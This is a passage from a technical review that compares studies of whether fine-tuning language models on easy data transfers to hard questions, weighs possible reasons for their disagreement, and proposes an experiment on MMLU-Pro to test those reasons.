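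The paper acknowledges much of this. It notes that the bound follows from known results and doesn't imply that harder data must have a higher KL, and it calls its use of the bound "interpretive". It also gives a version that replaces TV with a KL divergence between test and training questions, and warns that this version can become vacuous when the two differ greatly. It adds that finding the best difficulty efficiently on real data remains an open problem. The theory gives a reasonable way to think about the pattern, but the evidence for the pattern comes from the experiments.

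### Theories with a closer connection to difficulty

The shift towards harder data follows from theory in a simpler setting. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, analysed the perceptron, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Easy examples lie far from the boundary and hard ones close to it. They calculated the test error after training on only the easiest or hardest part of a dataset. Keeping the easy examples gave lower error when the original dataset was small, and keeping the hard ones gave lower error when it was large.

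Their explanation is that easy examples show roughly where the boundary lies, and hard examples determine its exact position. A learner with little data needs the rough position first. An image classifier trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, showed the same shift. Unlike the bound from Liu and colleagues, the perceptron calculation defines difficulty mathematically and derives from that definition whether easy or hard examples work better. But the perceptron starts with no knowledge, so the theory doesn't cover how a pretrained language model can forget what it could already do.

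To explain asymmetry, a theory also needs a measure of mismatch that depends on direction. KL divergence is asymmetric, but it is infinite in both directions when the training and test sets have no questions in common. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) proposes a "transfer exponent" that avoids this problem. It describes how quickly test error must fall as training error falls. In the simplest case, a training error of 1% guarantees a test error of at most 1% if the exponent is 1, but at most 10% if the exponent is 2. The exponent can change when the two distributions swap roles.

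An example adapted from *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can happen. The task is to decide whether a number between 0 and 1 is below 0.5, and the hard cases are the numbers between 0.45 and 0.55. A learner trained on the whole range might put the cut-off at 0.52, which gives an error of 2% on the whole range but 20% on the hard cases. If a learner trained only on the hard cases has a 2% error on them, its cut-off is 0.002 away from 0.5, so its error on the whole range is 0.2%.

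Hard examples transfer better in this task because one number determines every answer, and hard examples give the most precise estimate of that number. In the iGSM problems, a mistake in any step can make a model's 14-operation solution wrong, so a small set of such problems may be too difficult to learn from.

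## Why the studies disagree

The main studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing any two of them can't show which difference made their results disagree.

| Study | Difficulty measure | Tiers or bins | Training questions | Starting model | Training method | Compared with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues, 2024 | Six human measures; loss of small models | 2–3 | 8–10 in the prompt, or 160 | Llama-2-70b, base | Prompts, probes, QLoRA | No training and hard training (SGR) | Easy data nearly as good as hard data on hard tests |
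| Sun and colleagues, 2024 | MATH levels | 2 | Thousands | Llemma 7B and 34B, base | SFT; reinforcement learning with an evaluator | Training on all levels | Evaluators transfer to hard problems better than generators |
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | Reasoning steps | 2, in varying proportions | 2,500 | Llama3-8B | LoRA | Other proportions | Hard data raises consistency more |
| Ding and colleagues, 2024 | Results of people or of language models | 7 | 120 or about 372 in mathematics | GPT-3.5 Turbo; GPT-2 for chess | SFT | Random mixture of equal size | Gains mostly at matching difficulty |
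| Kordi and colleagues, 2025 | Rasch scores from thousands of models | 10 | 76 to 1,203 | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, instruction-tuned | SFT of all weights | Zero-shot baseline | Limited transfer in both directions |
| Pikus and colleagues, 2025 | The model's own failure rate | 3 | 10% of a pool | Qwen3, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 | GRPO | Untuned model and a random 10% | Hardest problems give the largest gains |
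| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Solution length; loss; failure rate | 7 (4 for failure rate) | 1,000 to 128,000 | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B, base | SFT | Untuned model | Best difficulty rises with the amount of data |

### Where the results really conflict

Kordi and colleagues suggest that Hase, Sun, Yang, Pikus and their colleagues may all have overestimated transfer, but there is less disagreement with three of these four groups than this implies. Sun and colleagues also found that transfer between difficulty levels was difficult when they fine-tuned generators. They were more optimistic about evaluators, which Kordi and colleagues didn't train. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Pikus and colleagues reported accuracy on easy questions after training on hard ones, so their results can't contradict the losses on easy BBH questions.

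The conflict between Kordi and colleagues and Hase and colleagues is more serious, and their benchmarks are similar enough to compare. On ARC, the difficulty of the training questions hardly mattered in either study. Hase and colleagues found that easy and hard examples helped by almost the same amount, while Kordi and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed almost nothing, whichever difficulty bin they used. On GSM8K, both groups found moderate transfer, at least in the Qwen models that Kordi and colleagues tested.

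The clearest contradiction is on MMLU-style exam questions. Hase and colleagues estimated that training on high-school questions gave 97% of the benefit of training on college questions, while Kordi and colleagues found that training on the easiest MMLU-Pro questions stopped helping on test questions of about middle difficulty and above. The interval around the 97% estimate reaches down to 38%, so chance may account for some of the difference. MMLU-Pro is also harder than MMLU and has more answer options. Still, a good explanation of the conflict should account for this case.

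### How one model can earn three verdicts

A model can have a high SGR but gain little over its zero-shot baseline and do worse than one trained on a mixture. For example, in the GRPO experiments in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 30.9% on five mathematics benchmarks before training, 33.6% after training on easy problems, 31.9% after training on hard ones and 37.6% after training on the full set.

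Easy training scored 2.7 points higher than no training, which was 270% of the gain from hard training, and 4.0 points lower than training on the full set. These figures only approximate the three measures, because the benchmarks include easy questions and the full training set was larger than the easy one. For the 7-billion-parameter model, easy training raised the average by 6.9 points while hard training lowered it by 0.6, so the ratio of the two changes, about −1,150%, is meaningless.

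Similar results can also seem to conflict when studies use different measures. Hase and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 did better on GSM8K and StrategyQA with complex examples in its prompt than with simple ones. On the hard questions in those two datasets, they estimate that easy examples gave 79% and 72% of the improvement that hard examples gave over no training. Hard examples did better in both studies, but Hase and colleagues emphasise that easy examples came fairly close. They also see no conflict between their findings and research showing that models struggle with problems that need more steps than their training problems did. Because their measure compares easy training with hard training and no training, a model can do well on it while still failing most hard problems.

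Differences in how the studies measure transfer don't explain their main conflict. The results of Hase and colleagues still look good when measured as gains over the zero-shot baseline. In their worked example, easy ARC examples raised accuracy on hard questions by 6.6 points, and the gain on hard GSM8K problems was probably 15 points or more. Both gains would appear as strongly positive cells in a heatmap like those of Kordi and colleagues.

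Calculating SGR from Kordi and colleagues' results is harder, because it requires the same-bin cells, which they left blank. The neighbouring bins are a rough substitute. Since the gains on MMLU-Pro were largest when the training and test bins were close in difficulty, the SGR for training on the easiest bin and testing on hard questions would probably be well below 97%. On ARC, where all the gains were near zero, the ratio would be mostly noise.

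The yardstick matters more for Ding and colleagues, since a shortfall against a mixture can hide an improvement over no training.

### Human and model-based difficulty

Kordi and colleagues think human difficulty labels are one reason the studies disagree. For example, their easiest bin includes an 8th-grade ARC question about the harm a dam can do, while their hardest includes a 3rd-grade question about a rolling ball. If the easy and hard tiers in human-graded studies contain much the same mix of questions that are easy and hard for a model, it would be unsurprising for them to work equally well as training data.

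The evidence gives little support to the reasonable argument that the studies disagree because human ratings don't capture what is difficult for models. Hase and colleagues also sorted questions by how well four small models from different developers predicted the answers, and the supervision gap recovered (SGR) remained high. This was a fairly direct test, since they kept the student model and prompting method the same across difficulty measures. The human ratings also matched difficulty for models somewhat, since Llama-2-70b was less accurate on questions that people rated as harder.

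Ding and colleagues' results also count against this argument. Their difficulty scores come from students' results for competition mathematics and from language models for GSM8K, yet on both, training on hard problems did much worse than training on a mixture. Studies have therefore found both strong and weak transfer whether difficulty was measured by humans or by models. However, Ding and colleagues and Hase and colleagues also judged transfer by different standards.

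Liu and colleagues also changed only the measure of difficulty and saw the same trend with all three of their measures. But those measures reflect what is hard for a model or how much it has to write, so this doesn't test whether the trend holds when difficulty is measured by school grade.

A Rasch score based on thousands of models may separate easy from hard questions more cleanly than a score based on four small models. Kordi and colleagues could have tested this by also training their models on questions grouped by human labels. They compared the two rankings but trained only on the Rasch bins.

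### What counts as a large gap

Studies on both sides report that transfer weakens as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions grows. Kordi and colleagues consider their results consistent with the decline Hase and colleagues saw with grade-school examples, and suggest that earlier studies found stronger transfer partly because they compared neighbouring difficulty levels.

That doesn't fit the loss-based comparison in Hase and colleagues, where the easy tier was the easiest 30% of questions and the hard tier the hardest 30%. On a ten-bin scale, this is like training on bins 0 to 2 and testing on bins 7 to 9, an average distance of seven bins. Kordi and colleagues saw the benefit of training on the easiest MMLU-Pro bin fade after about five bins.

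The same distance in rank can also correspond to different distances in difficulty. Hase and colleagues combined the Easy and Challenge parts of ARC, while Kordi and colleagues used only the Challenge part. Seven bins therefore probably covered a wider range of difficulty in Hase and colleagues' study, yet that study found stronger transfer. A wider gap should weaken transfer, so the width of the gap can explain why results vary within each study, but not why the two studies differ on ARC.

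Nobody knows how wide the gap was on the Rasch scale in the human-graded comparisons. If school grade poorly predicts a question's Rasch score, 3rd-grade and 8th-grade questions may be only about one bin apart on average. In that case, the argument about gap width is the same as the argument about human labels and has the same weakness.

Easy and hard data can also differ in ways other than difficulty, such as format. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, most training methods transferred from short plans to longer ones, but transfer between different representations of the same procedure was almost zero or negative. Two difficulty bins that contain different formats could therefore show poor transfer because of the formats alone. This is a particular worry for BBH, which combines many kinds of task.

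### How much training the models received

Liu and colleagues (2026) made the most explicit attempt to reconcile findings about easy and hard training data, attributing the disagreement to differences in training set size. They addressed a slightly different dispute, about whether developers should filter out easy or hard examples before fine-tuning, and they cite neither Hase and colleagues nor Kordi and colleagues.

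Their experiments varied data size while holding the difficulty range, model and training settings fixed, so they are good evidence that size matters. It's less clear that size explains the conflict between the two transfer studies. In five of the six main datasets used by Kordi and colleagues, a bin has fewer questions than the smallest training set in the grid, which has 1,000. But Hase and colleagues used even fewer questions and found better transfer. Kordi and colleagues also found their clearest failure of easy-to-hard transfer on MMLU-Pro, which has the largest bins.

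The number of questions is a poor guide to how much training a model received, because Kordi and colleagues made more passes in smaller batches than Liu and colleagues did. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was ten times higher in the later study. With the type of optimiser that both groups used, adding up the learning rate over all the updates gives a crude idea of how far training could move each weight:

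| Training run | Updates | Sum of learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| Kordi and colleagues, one ARC bin | 75 | about 0.0002 |
| Liu and colleagues, 1,000 examples | 16 | about 0.0008 |
| Kordi and colleagues, one MMLU-Pro bin | 755 | about 0.0019 |

By this measure, training in the ARC runs was about a quarter as strong as in the weakest runs in the grid and a tenth as strong as in the MMLU-Pro runs. This supports the suspicion that ARC showed no transfer because the models had barely changed. That explanation doesn't account for the MMLU-Pro result, because training there was considerably stronger.

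### The starting model and the training method

Hase and colleagues think easy examples draw out knowledge from pretraining. This would explain why training on easy data worked better in their study than in older ones, whose models had learned much less in pretraining. In one older study, BERT, a small language model from 2018, did worse on commonsense questions after training on easy data than after training on hard data.

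Their explanation could also account for the pessimistic results from newer models. An instruction-tuned model has already learned to answer questions in the expected way, so a few easy examples may elicit little more from it. Further improvement would require learning something new, and easy questions may not teach much of what hard questions require. A base model has much more to gain from seeing what a good answer looks like. This would explain why easy examples helped a lot in one study and little in the other, even if difficulty works the same way in both.

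The studies may disagree because some fine-tuned base models and others fine-tuned instruction-tuned models, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Hase and colleagues included a chat-tuned version of Llama-2-70b in their appendix and describe their findings as robust across models, which counts somewhat against this explanation. However, Kordi and colleagues trained no base models, and no study in the table fine-tuned the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model on the same difficulty bins. Model size is a less likely cause, since the supervision gap recovered (SGR) in Hase and colleagues' study was similar from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

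A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the model can't permanently forget anything, whereas retraining every weight can damage existing abilities. Hase and colleagues tested the training method more directly using QLoRA, a form of supervised fine-tuning, and found that SGR stayed high except on GSM8K. Supervised training therefore doesn't always prevent easy-to-hard transfer. But their QLoRA runs were very short, and longer training of the whole model could behave differently.

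The planning experiments are more informative because they compared several methods on the same easy problems, and only plain SFT failed to transfer to harder ones. GRPO did best, but it might help much less on MMLU-Pro, where questions often have no procedure in common.

GRPO doesn't settle which difficulty to train on, either, since the best choice depends on the model's pass rate.

### The style of the solutions

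Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the solutions in its training data, and hard questions often come with a different kind of solution than easy ones. Kordi and colleagues found direct evidence that the kind of solution matters when fine-tuning on the MATH dataset's own solutions lowered every model's score.

Liu and colleagues cite other research that supports the same conclusion. In one study, solutions written by language models were better training data than human-written ones, partly because the base model assigned the text a higher probability. In another, several models answered the same question, and fine-tuning worked better on the answers most like the student model's own.

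The style of the training answers could explain some of the poor results in mathematics, including the difference between Qwen and Llama on GSM8K. Hase and colleagues used reasoning written by people for GSM8K, and Llama-2-70b benefited from it, perhaps because a base model has no established style to disrupt. But style does not explain the conflict where it is clearest, on multiple-choice questions such as those in MMLU-Pro, because a training answer there can be as short as a single letter, which has very little style.

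### Which explanations have the most support

The training method is probably the best-supported explanation. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* varied only the training method and found the expected difference. The method could also plausibly explain why training sometimes lowered scores in the ten-bin study but rarely did so with prompts. The starting model is the next best-supported explanation. It would simply explain the small gains on instruction-tuned models, but nobody has isolated its effect, and the chat-tuned Llama model is a possible counterexample. The two factors may well interact, since retraining can do more damage to a model that already answers well.

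The choice of measure ranks third among the explanations. It can certainly change a study's conclusion, and it accounts for much of the apparent conflict with Ding and colleagues, but it doesn't explain the contradiction on exam questions. Individual studies provide good evidence that data size and solution style matter, but these factors explain the main conflict poorly. So does the width of the gap between easy and hard data, since the study with stronger transfer had gaps at least as wide.

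The difficulty measure is the explanation with the least support, even though Kordi and colleagues put it first among theirs. They also mention their broader set of benchmarks, which could make their overall conclusion more reliable but can't explain different results on similar questions.

### An experiment that could settle it

An experiment that could settle the disagreement would vary each of these factors separately within a single dataset. MMLU-Pro would be a good choice because the results conflict most clearly on exam questions, and it has about 12,000 of them, some labeled as high-school or college level.

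The researchers would sort the questions into ten Rasch bins and set aside half of each bin for testing. They would draw training sets from the easiest, middle and hardest thirds of the remaining questions, plus a random mixture. Each set would come in two sizes, 160 questions to match the QLoRA experiments and 1,000 to match the smallest set in the 2026 grid. They would also make two sets of 160 questions using only the human labels, one from high school and one from college. Every set would need a similar balance of subjects, or a difference between physics and law could look like a difference in difficulty.

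The researchers would then train the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model on each set, using QLoRA, full SFT and GRPO. One stronger model would write all the solutions for supervised training, and a second version of full SFT would use only the answer letters. The stronger model will fail some of the hardest questions, so the researchers would have to leave those out of every method's training set. They would also test both models before fine-tuning, with ten examples from each set in the prompt.

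With five random seeds, this comes to 400 training runs, slightly fewer than the 420 behind the main heatmaps of Kordi and colleagues, although the GRPO runs would take more compute. Each test bin would have about 600 questions, so the choice of questions would give a single score a standard error of at most 2 points. Because the training and test questions would be different, the researchers could fill in the diagonal and calculate all three yardsticks for every model.

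| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Training method | Easy data helps on hard questions with prompts or GRPO, but not with full SFT |
| Starting model | Easy data helps the base model much more than the instruction-tuned one |
| Yardstick | The same models have a high SGR, small gains over zero-shot and a shortfall against the mixture |
| Data size | Easy data works better with 160 questions and hard data with 1,000 |
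| Solution style | Transfer is weak after training on written solutions but stronger after training on letters |
| Width of the gap | Transfer fades with distance at a similar rate for every model and method |
| Difficulty measure | High-school questions transfer well to college ones, but the easiest Rasch third transfers poorly to the hardest |

More than one of these results could occur. For instance, if full SFT damaged only the instruction-tuned model, neither the method nor the starting model alone would explain the conflict.

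A smaller version of the experiment could test only the two best-supported explanations. It would train both starting models on 160 questions, either all easy, all hard or a mix, using QLoRA and full SFT. With five seeds for each combination, this would take 60 runs.
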